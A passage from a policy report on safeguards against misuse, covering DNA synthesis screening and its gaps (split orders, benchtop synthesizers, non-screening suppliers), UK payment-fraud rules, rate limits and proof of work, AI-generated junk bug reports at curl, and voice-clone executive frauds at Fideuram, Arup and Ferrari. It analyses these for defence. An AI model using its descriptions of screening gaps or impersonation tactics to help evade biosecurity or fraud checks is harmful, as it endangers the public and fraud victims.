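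IFP argues that one careless company doesn't undo the work of all the others if attackers can't tell which company is careless and a refused order can bring the police. A simplified version of this argument shows how much it depends on the threat of police action. It assumes that companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, that the attacker picks companies at random, and that a refused attacker tries again unless arrested or scared off.

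| Share of companies that screen | Attacker succeeds if refusals have no consequences | Attacker succeeds if half of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% |

If attackers face no consequences for failed attempts, a patient one eventually succeeds even if every company screens. If they do face consequences, each additional company that screens lowers the attacker's chances by more than the one before. Going from 10% to 20% coverage lowers them by five percentage points, and going from 80% to 100% lowers them by 26. IFP's own model, built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, has more steps but produces a similar pattern. In that model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the gains come quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP sets 80% as its target.

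The weak point is deterrence, which nobody has measured for bioterrorists. IFP relies on evidence from LoJack, a hidden car tracker that cut thefts sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. But car thieves are numerous and hear about each other's arrests, while would-be bioterrorists are so few that they have little chance to learn that ordering DNA is risky.

Keeping attackers from learning which companies screen also conflicts with the new US policy. IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, because a list would reveal which ones don't. But the policy requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers, so they need some way to find out which suppliers are certified.

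### Split orders and benchtop machines

If a buyer divides a DNA sequence among several manufacturers, none of them sees the whole. Software can already look for dangerous combinations within a single order, but competitors would have to share information about their customers' work to spot them across companies. IFP says the industry has begun work on a clearinghouse for this, but that much remains to be done. The problem is worse for short pieces of DNA, because up to five times as many companies make them and their purpose is harder to tell. The free tool SecureDNA can check pieces as short as 30 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with few false alarms.

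Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. In late 2024 they could not replace a manufacturer, because they made pieces of up to about 120 base pairs and the most advanced one on sale cost $292,000. Forecasters recruited through the prediction site Metaculus expected a machine that makes pieces of 5,000 base pairs by about September 2028, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between August 2027 and May 2030. Their median forecast was that manufacturers would sell only 54 such machines worldwide by 2030. Those forecasts are two years old, and AI has sped up much research since then, so the machines may come sooner.

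The small number of machines is a reason to act now, since building a lock into a few dozen new machines is much easier than adding one to thousands already in laboratories. A fairly simple lock would make the machine refuse any job that an outside screening service has not approved. An air gap, which protects a water pump, makes these machines less safe, because a machine that never connects to anything can refuse a job but can't report that somebody keeps trying. SecureDNA gets around this for laboratories that must stay offline by having staff submit the sequence from another computer and carry the approval to the machine on a small hardware token. The technology exists, but in June 2026 IFP said that nobody in the world was working full-time on securing these machines.

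### The rules in December 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) shows that US policy has moved in small steps, mostly in response to events. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after the poliovirus work. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded researchers could buy only from suppliers that said they screened. The framework relied on suppliers' own claims, and later tests found that some of them screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

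The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. It will apply in stages and take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. According to NTI, those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
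- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also run mock attacks on the suppliers and the software, which makes the kind of test MIT ran as an outsider part of the system. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the breach can count against their whole university.

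The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王方 quotes several critics. Esvelt objects that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves out shorter pieces. Gronvall points out that machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. These older machines make only short pieces, so the exemption matters less for now. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. A later president can also rewrite the policy.

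Only Congress can extend the duty to screen to everyone. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require manufacturers to screen orders and customers, with audits and fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A narrower bill, H.R. 10197, followed in the House in August 2026. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a single combined law early in the next one.

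Other governments are at earlier stages. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and has said it will make screening compulsory if necessary. The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which is otherwise largely deregulatory. New Zealand's government has introduced a bill.

China has about a third of the world's DNA manufacturers and does not require them to screen orders. Two of the largest, BGI and GenScript, belong to the IGSC. Article 63 of China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor materials and equipment that terrorists could use to make biological weapons, and ChinaTalk thinks officials could use this and other passages as a basis for screening. It suggests that Washington and Beijing each regulate their own companies and publish the totals, since neither would lose by going first. Under a treaty, they would have to settle who inspects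 whom.

### Burden and displacement

Complaints about the burden are strongest at universities. Esvelt, who supports the new policy, expects it to create enormous work for biosafety officers. A biologist who orders DNA every week will notice if a supplier takes several days to clear each flag. IFP therefore aims, among other things, to keep access cheap and easy for legitimate buyers, which depends mostly on reducing false alarms.

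A second worry is that strict American rules will send business to Chinese manufacturers. ChinaTalk replies that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, and that the largest companies wouldn't have chosen to screen if it seriously hurt them. This is convincing for drug companies and large manufacturers, but less so for small manufacturers with thin margins, which are the most likely to be skipping screening now.

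Attackers may also turn to companies in countries without such rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep American customers, even without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German manufacturer that had already bought a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is only one company, but it adopted the safeguard without a German law requiring it or an attack prompting it.

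### If a pathogen gets through

Gronvall regards screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals. The simplest physical backstop is a stockpile of reusable respirators, which are rubber-like half-masks with replaceable filters. They protect the wearer at least as well as a disposable N95 mask, last for years, and work against any airborne disease, whether it came from a market, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. A mask and filters cost roughly $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers in the United States would cost about $1.5 billion, plus storage, fitting and spare filters. ChinaTalk estimates that COVID-19 cost the US economy about $26 billion a day at its peak, so the masks would cost about as much as the country was then losing every hour and a half. The United States went into 2020 with a small fraction of the masks it needed. It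 has since rebuilt its reserve mainly with disposable masks, which expire, and no government appears to hold enough reusable respirators for all its essential workers.

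## Records from deployed systems: payment checks and rate limits

Banks, unlike DNA manufacturers, have many real attacks to learn from. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, so the payment comes from the right person with the right password. British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to Payment Expert (2026). Since 2020 the UK has introduced a payee-name check, compulsory refunds for victims and longer delays for suspicious payments. The UK's records show how well such measures work and what it takes to make banks adopt them.

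### The payee-name check

Britain's payee-name check is called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payee, the bank that holds the payee's account reports whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The customer can ignore the answer.

The check took almost seven years to go from a design to near-complete coverage. An industry forum published the blueprint in December 2017. In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, ordered the six largest banking groups to build the check, and they began offering it in mid-2020. Those six handled about 90% of transactions on Faster Payments, the network for near-instant bank transfers. By October 2022 only 59 firms offered the check, so the regulator ordered about 400 more to join, some by October 2023 and the rest by October 2024. More than 320 organisations now take part, covering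 over 99% of Faster Payments, and customers make more than two million checks a day, according to the regulator.

In the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the smaller firms cite the cost, account formats that didn't fit the first version, and the lack of any legal duty as reasons for waiting. Of the 36 organisations that answered a question about whether the checks should be compulsory, 35 said yes, although 14 of those 35 were unhappy about being covered by the order or about their deadline. Some said a legal order would help them get the budget. Few customers choose a bank for its name checks, so competition didn't push firms to add them either.

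Fraudsters moved to the banks that didn't check names. Those banks handled less than 5% of Faster Payments by value but received 15% to 20% of the money from the scams that a name check can catch. The regulator noted that this had not persuaded them to adopt the check. The theory of misplaced liability predicts this, since the victims mostly banked elsewhere and the receiving banks rarely had to refund anyone.

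To measure the effect, the regulator compared scam payments sent from the six big groups to banks with the check against those sent to banks without it. It counted only the kinds of scam that a name check might stop.

| Period compared with July–September 2020 | Effect on value | Effect on number |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| October–December 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| January–March 2022 | −16% | −21% |
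| April–June 2022 | none discernible | none discernible |

The gain had disappeared within two years. Several banks said that fraudsters had adapted by persuading customers to ignore the warning. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit random variation in the measure. The comparison also overstates the early gain, because a scam that moves from a bank with the check to one without it counts as a success for the first bank, even though the victim loses the same money. Payments that customers misdirected by accident fell by 35% in the first full year, and people who mistype an account number aren't trying to get around the check.

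The check works when the account doesn't belong to the party the victim thinks they are paying, as when someone poses as the police, a bank, a supplier or the victim's own chief executive. Those four categories made up about half of the losses in 2021. The check can't do much against some other frauds, such as investment and romance scams, because the victim has often been told whose account it is and the name matches.

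Mismatches on legitimate payments weaken the warning further. Faster Payments carries roughly 1,100 scam payments a day. If nicknames or typing mistakes caused mismatches in 1% of two million daily checks, customers would see 20,000 unnecessary warnings a day, many times the number of scams.

The regulator estimated that costs and benefits would be close to even. It expected the extension to 400 more firms to prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud and about £2 million of misdirected payments a year, for about £20 million a year in running costs. It went ahead because it thought the fraud figure was too low. The estimate came from years when fraudsters could move to many banks that didn't check names, and they would have few left once nearly every bank did. An outside technology provider said that fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in another European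 country with near-complete coverage, but such firms sell the service.

### Making the receiving bank pay half

Britain first tried refunds through a voluntary code, which many large banks signed from 2019. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, and the other firms refunded 17%. The banks that received the money generally paid nothing, even when a criminal had opened the account with them.

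A compulsory rule replaced the code on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally refund the loss within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. The rule caps a claim at £85,000 and lets the bank deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes larger companies, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts. A larger company that wires money to a fake chief executive therefore still bears the loss.

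The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to study the rule's first year. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) draws on surveys, 25 interviews, and data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compares April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025, and treats the months between as a transition because banks already knew the rule was coming. It dates each scam by when it happened and adjusts for a yearly peak in summer. Because many recent victims had not yet come forward, it counts only scams reported within six months, which account for about 80% of the value of all scams.

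On that basis, the value of scams was about 21% lower after the rule, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses also dropped from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a fall in total payments can't explain the decline. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, and rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value purchase scams.

Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year than before. Of that, £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on claims, disputes and reporting. Their total refunds stayed the same because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Each extra pound of spending went with a fall in fraud of £1.30 to £1.66, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

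The largest falls came at the banks that had been worst:

| | Five banks with the highest fraud rates before the rule | Five banks with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud arriving in their accounts | fell by 52% to 94% | fell by up to 23%, or not at all |
| Fraud leaving their customers' accounts | fell by 43% to 88% | from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

Relative to the payments they handled, the worst banks had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best. Firms that had stayed out of the voluntary code tended to be the worst, and they also faced the largest new costs.

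The interviews support the link. One firm outside the code said its new exposure led its chief executive to review all its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, and clearer name-check messages, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. Firms that already refunded their customers said the rule mainly sped up existing plans. The rule's clearest effect on these firms was in finding money mules, because they had never before had to pay for fraud arriving in accounts they ran.

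Since October 2023 the regulator has also published figures on how the largest banking groups handle these scams. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few cited them as a reason to spend money, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the banks that did badly. Publishing the figures changed little by itself, whereas firms that were liable for half the loss rebuilt their controls.

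Much of what the banks bought was monitoring software, some of it using AI. Shifting liability to banks gives them a reason to stop fraud but doesn't prescribe a method, so the evaluation is better evidence for the shift than for any particular low-tech safeguard.

### How much of the fall to credit

The rule took effect at every bank on the same day, so the study has no control group. The Payment Systems Regulator announced that losses had fallen "due to the policy". Frontier Economics makes a weaker claim, that the rule caused at least part of the fall.

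Some improvement at the worst banks would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next. Some of these firms were also new and still building basic controls. But luck alone doesn't easily explain falls of more than half at all five of the worst receiving banks.

Other rules changed at nearly the same time. The name-check deadlines fell in October 2023 and October 2024, and a law allowing longer payment delays took effect on 30 October 2024. Frontier Economics gives the name check little of the credit because the big banks had offered it since 2020. That is reasonable for the market as a whole but less convincing for the smaller firms with the worst records, some of which were probably adding name checks in those months.

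Fraud may also have moved to places the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they had been climbing since before the rule. The rule's net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year if it caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others. That range includes £18 million of benefit from the second assumption. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because the estimate is calculated as if fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule, and online payments and AI tools would probably have pushed it up.

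Frontier Economics found that industry figures broadly agree with the evaluation once investment scams are removed and the dates are aligned. Without those adjustments, they appear to contradict it. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported the 19% rise in losses for 2025. It then reported losses of £316 million for the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). But UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, and it includes businesses and international payments. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light, according to one claims firm's count of 594 cases, so many of the claims closed in 2025 involve payments made before the rule began.

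Delay can explain the rising totals for only a little longer. A claim closed in early 2026 after an 18-month delay would date from the second half of 2024, which could be before or after the rule took effect. If the totals are still rising in 2027, delay can't be the reason, and either fraud has moved or the first-year fall didn't last.

Critics had also predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud, though some banks suspected more invented claims than they could prove. This is weak evidence so far, because only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025.

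The evidence that liability made banks invest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced fraud overall. The firms described the investment directly, and it was largest where the liability was new. This evidence doesn't settle whether banks were the best party to charge. About 69% of these scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms, which pay nothing under the rule. UK Finance argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds are not stopping the fraud, and it calls for tougher duties on social media companies. Its members pay the refunds, so they have an interest in sharing the cost, but the theory that justified charging receiving banks applies just as well to a platform that sells advertisements to scammers.

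### Holding a suspicious payment

Money sent through Faster Payments reaches a fraudster almost immediately. In the first year of the refund rule, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

British law used to require banks to complete most transfers by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. According to Frontier Economics, the government wanted to give banks time to investigate complex cases with little disruption to honest payers. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the effect of these holds on fraud from that of the refund rule.

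Fraud accounts for £116 of every £1 million sent, so delaying every payment would hold up about £8,600 for each pound stolen. Banks therefore delay only payments that look risky, and several told Frontier Economics that they had replaced simple thresholds based on the amount with models that account for the type of scam and the customer's circumstances. Banks can delay a payment without AI, but they often need it to choose which payments to delay.

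A hold also doesn't help if the customer still believes the swindler when it ends. Banks described specialist staff who phone customers to persuade them to reconsider, which the banks call "breaking the spell". The four days are useful mainly because they give staff time to make these calls.

Frontier Economics found that the extra friction fell mostly on cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected mules and possibly vulnerable customers. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. The friction still burdens honest people in those groups, but Frontier Economics couldn't estimate that burden in pounds.

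### What a cap on attempts buys

A rate limit protects a short code by capping the number of guesses. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who gets three tries before the machine keeps the card has a 0.03% chance of guessing a randomly chosen code. With unlimited tries at one a second, a program would get through all 10,000 in two hours and 47 minutes, and on average would find the right one in half that time.

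Lockouts also inconvenience honest owners. Someone who forgets their card's code can't use the card until they get help. Online lockouts can be worse, because a stranger can deliberately lock someone out of their account by typing three wrong passwords. Many services therefore slow down repeated attempts instead of blocking them.

Each card has its own cap, so a gang with 1,000 stolen cards gets 3,000 tries and a 26% chance of opening at least one of them. What the cap costs an attacker depends on a simple division:

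cost per attempt = price of a new identity ÷ attempts allowed per identity

Stolen cards are hard to get in bulk, so the limit of three tries per card has worked for decades. New web domains are so cheap that spam filters added only a cent to the cost of each phishing email in Heiding's cost model. When accounts are free, a cap on attempts per account adds nothing to the cost of each attempt, however low the cap.

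### Floods at the open door

The best-documented failure of this kind involves curl, a free program for moving data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Few of the people who sent reports to the project were attackers, and most wanted a reward or thought they were helping. But a report takes minutes to generate and hours to answer, the same imbalance as in a deliberate flood.

Curl used to pay $500 to $10,000 for each genuine security flaw. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that about one report in six was once real, and that by early 2026 the figure was one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). A report from May 2025 described an attack in convincing detail and included output from a debugging session, but the session was invented and the function blamed for the flaw didn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* records seven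 submissions within 16 hours in January 2026.

Stenberg's team tried one barrier after another:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A form asking reporters to declare AI use | Worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it |
| Banning people who sent AI-made junk | A banned user could open a new account the next day |
| Publicly shaming them | Helped, but too little |
| Ending the rewards, early 2026 | Reports kept coming |
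| Closing to reports for all of July 2026 | Reports stopped for the month |
| Two open code changes per contributor, October 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Making reports of minor flaws public, from 26 October 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The bans failed because people could get new identities for free. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that ending the payments didn't reduce the number of security reports, which suggests that money was not the main motive for reporting or that news of the change spread slowly.

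Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false vulnerability reports have been practically gone since spring 2026, and that every report in recent months has involved AI to some extent. Maintainers can no longer handle the flood by throwing reports away, because they can't responsibly ignore real flaws. Willison's *26th May 2026* quotes Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, or more than one a day. In October about ten a day came in for several days running, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (2026). His slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at hours to days per report. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would keep two or three people busy full time.

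The July closure is the nearest thing to an experiment. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that one person wrote to a private address anyway, no emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to keep its access. The maintainers caught up on other work and took holidays. But a quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who found a serious flaw in early July had to wait up to a month to report it, and Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained an edge. Security teams on projects that stayed open saw no drop in reports.

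The October changes burden different people. The limit on open code changes applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so a careful volunteer with five good repairs must queue them. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Handling these in public lets outsiders help, but it also shows attackers a minor flaw before everyone has the repair.

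Curl's experience is extreme but not unique. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (*Copilot or Culprit?*, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found signs of AI in 0.7% of those from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because they could count AI only where the discussion revealed its use. They also note that Google and HackerOne, whose site handles curl's reports, suspended some reporting channels. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes other projects that screen reports before a person reads them.

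The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld had faced the same problem earlier. It stopped taking stories in February 2023 after about 500 machine-written ones arrived in under three weeks, and reopened the following month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had considered charging a fee or accepting only known authors. Either would have reduced the number of machine-written submissions, but a fee would have excluded writers who couldn't afford it, and accepting only known authors would have excluded the beginners the magazine wanted to find.

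Curl's website serves 75 terabytes a month, largely to automated programs, many of them collecting text to train AI. A sponsor covers the bandwidth, so the traffic does not harm curl, but Stenberg pointed out that many other projects have no such sponsor. A limit on requests per address does little against a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses.

### Paying in computing time

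If identities are free, a service can instead charge for each request or require the requester's computer to do some work. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the second approach in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). Before a mail system accepts a message, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle that is moderately hard to solve but very easy to check. The puzzle depends on the message, its recipient and the date, so nobody can reuse an old answer. Such a scheme is now called proof of work.

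The simplest version is Hashcash, which Adam Back devised in 1997:

1. The sender's computer joins the recipient's address, the date and a trial number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random.
2. If the result doesn't begin with 20 zeros, the computer changes the trial number and runs the function again. On average this takes about a million tries.
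3. The receiver runs the function once, with the number that worked, and sees the zeros.

One message costs an honest sender a moment of computing, and a million messages cost a spammer a million moments.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. They then found from a large internet provider's records that a puzzle that hard would stop a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much email as they already did.

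If a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message, it can send 8,640 messages a day. A criminal with 10,000 hijacked machines could still send about 86 million a day without paying for the electricity. A charity with one computer would need more than 11 days to send its newsletter to 100,000 subscribers.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that proof of work becomes practical against spam if senders with a good record get easier puzzles. That means keeping a record for each sender, and free identities are again a problem because a spammer can abandon a bad record and start over. Every new sender therefore has to get the hard puzzle, so legitimate newcomers do more work than established senders.

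Proof of work has since come back as a defence against scrapers. Since 2025 many open-source projects have protected their websites with a program called Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before the page loads. Proof of work suits this use better than email, because a reader opens a few pages while a scraper requests millions. But an old phone solves the puzzle much more slowly than a data centre does, so the poorest honest visitors wait longest for each page.

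The puzzle adds very little to the cost of sending AI-written messages. Ten seconds on a rented processor, at about four cents an hour, costs roughly a hundredth of a cent. Heiding's AI system cost about four cents per target, so the puzzle would have added about 0.3%.

Charging money works better but has the same problem with honest users. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested that curl charge $10 for each report and pay back $20 if the flaw is real. Someone whose reports are right one time in 20 would lose $9 a report on average, which should stop most junk reports. But anyone right less than half the time would also lose money, and before AI only about one curl report in six was right. At that rate, honest researchers in 2020 would have lost almost $7 a report on average.

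A better requirement for submitting a bug report is evidence that the bug exists. A reproducer is a short program that makes the bug happen. Like the puzzles Dwork and Naor wanted, it is easy to check, because a false one fails as soon as somebody runs it. Unlike a puzzle solution, it is also useful to the person who receives it. AI has made reproducers much easier to write, so requiring one no longer limits the number of reports, but it still separates real bugs from false ones. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce it, while using AI to write the report made no difference.

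Somebody still has to run the reproducer, ideally on an isolated machine. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-made reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others. Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 AI-found bugs, each with a reproducer and a person who had checked it and would answer questions. At the time of writing, maintainers had accepted 69.8% of them, compared with 25.5% of reports in the whole dataset. Some of that gap must come from the care researchers take when testing their own advice.

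## Incident reports: missing call-backs and isolated networks

The British payment records cover hundreds of thousands of scam payments, but they don't show what a fraudster told a particular victim or who could have stopped the money. Journalists, courts and companies provide those details for individual incidents. In one of the most fully reported cases, Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's largest banking group, Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million to fraudsters over three days in February 2026.

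### The Fideuram payments

On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, got a WhatsApp message from somebody posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The message described an urgent chance to buy a foreign bank, which had to stay secret and be paid for through Fideuram. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the impostor said technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly. Nearly €100 million was a normal sum for such a deal, and Fideuram manages about €450 billion.

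Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, reconstructs the next steps from a Milan court's seizure decree. Molesini noticed that the message hadn't come from the number he had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references convinced him. Then a man called, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, a senior partner at the law firm A&O Shearman. He asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers. Eleven payment instructions followed on the firm's headed paper.

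Molesini knows the real Nastasi and thought he recognised his voice. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the callers had copied the voice with AI. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Nastasi knew nothing about the fraud, and the fraudsters had not broken into any computer system.

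The fraudsters had also sent a WhatsApp message to Dario Tramarin, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would make the payments. Posing as the company's chief executive, they told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. When the real Molesini made that request, Tramarin took it as confirmation of the message.

| Date | Transfers | Amount | Destination | Returned or frozen |
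|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98 million | A Portuguese company | Part of the €13.1 million frozen in Portugal, at most |
| 24 February | 6 | about €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies | The rest of that €13.1 million |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.565 million | A company account in Hong Kong | All of it |

According to Williams, the Portuguese bank BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious. Reuters reports that Fideuram spotted the irregularities itself. Both may be true, since a warning from BPI would have prompted Fideuram to run its own checks. Fideuram recovered everything it had sent that day but only a quarter of what it had sent on the two days before. The rest passed through foreign accounts and was converted into cryptocurrency.

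Newspapers disagree about the loss. Reuters reports €95 million stolen, roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million, which accounts for the difference. Williams reports the decree's figures as €42.565 million returned, €13.1 million frozen and about €39.5 million missing, which add up to the €95.18 million sent. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the loss at €39.5 million. The decree's figures are preferable, although Williams's account of them is second-hand.

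### A second channel that the fraudsters chose

No call-back from Fideuram reached Messina, the supposed source of the request. Molesini had Messina's real number and had noticed that the message came from a different one. Phoning Messina wouldn't have broken the secrecy, since he had supposedly asked for it.

Molesini did get confirmation through another channel, from a second person whose voice he knew. But the fraudsters had chosen that channel, as the gang in the US indictment allegedly did with its fake lawyer, so it protected him no better than the first message. The headed paper, the power of attorney and the message to Tramarin also came from the fraudsters, so none of the four apparent confirmations was independent.

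Fideuram also had a second person in the payment chain. If Tramarin had phoned Molesini to check, the real Molesini would have sincerely confirmed the request. A call-back therefore has to go to the person who supposedly started the request, not just to the last colleague who passed it on. Tramarin could have exposed the fraud by phoning Fideuram's chief executive, whose name was on the false message he had received.

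A payment delay alone would have helped less than it seems from the dates. A two-day hold on payments to new payees would have kept all the money at Fideuram until 25 February. But BPI raised the alarm because suspicious money had arrived there, so a hold would probably have delayed that warning too. Someone would still have had to phone Messina during those two days.

It is hard to judge how much the cloned voice mattered. The case is some evidence that a clone can fool even people who know the speaker. But the claim that AI produced the voice rests on the newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke the story, and on Reuters' unnamed sources. Williams' account of the decree describes an impostor using Nastasi's name and doesn't mention cloning. The scammers' cover story is also older than voice cloning. Williams recalls a US ring that took a little over a million dollars by posing as executives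 and persuading employees to wire money for confidential deals, including secret takeovers. That case ended in a 43-month sentence in 2018.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more frauds on banks that involved cloned voices. According to il Giornale, a bank manager authorised transfers of about €24 million in May 2026, and the money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The paper also reports that a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money. La Stampa names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as targets alongside Fideuram. The prosecutors have not linked the three inquiries. In 2025 the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million to a caller who sounded like Italy's defence minister and asked for money to free two hostages. The hostages did not exist, and prosecutors recovered nearly all of the money.

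### Arup and Ferrari

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million to fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024. Its finance worker was suspicious of the first message, which seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. The fraudsters then invited him to a video meeting with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers to five local accounts and did not call back to check with head office until about a week later, when he discovered the fraud.

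Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video from public footage and did not really converse with him. If so, an unexpected question might have ended the meeting.

In July 2024, an executive at the car maker Ferrari got WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from an unfamiliar number in the name of Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive, Bloomberg reported. Then someone called him, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

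| | Fideuram | Arup | Ferrari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign the target noticed | An unfamiliar number | A secret transaction | An unfamiliar number and an odd tone |
| What the target relied on next | A call the fraudsters placed | A meeting the fraudsters set up | A question the target made up |
| Money still missing | about €39.5 million | about $25.6 million | None |

In all three cases the target noticed something wrong. At Fideuram and Arup, the fraudsters themselves reassured the target. This fits the laboratory finding that people often go along with scam callers after voicing suspicion, and it suggests that more training in spotting warning signs would have helped little.

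The personal question worked at Ferrari but is weaker than a call-back. The target has to think of a question while an apparent superior is pressing for an answer, and most people would find that embarrassing. The answer must also be something no outsider can find, such as a book recommended over lunch rather than in an email the fraudsters may have read. Employees can follow a rule like "phone the number on file before any new payee gets money" without having to think quickly or suspect anything, and a chairman or chief executive has no reason to take offence if it applies to everybody.

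### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

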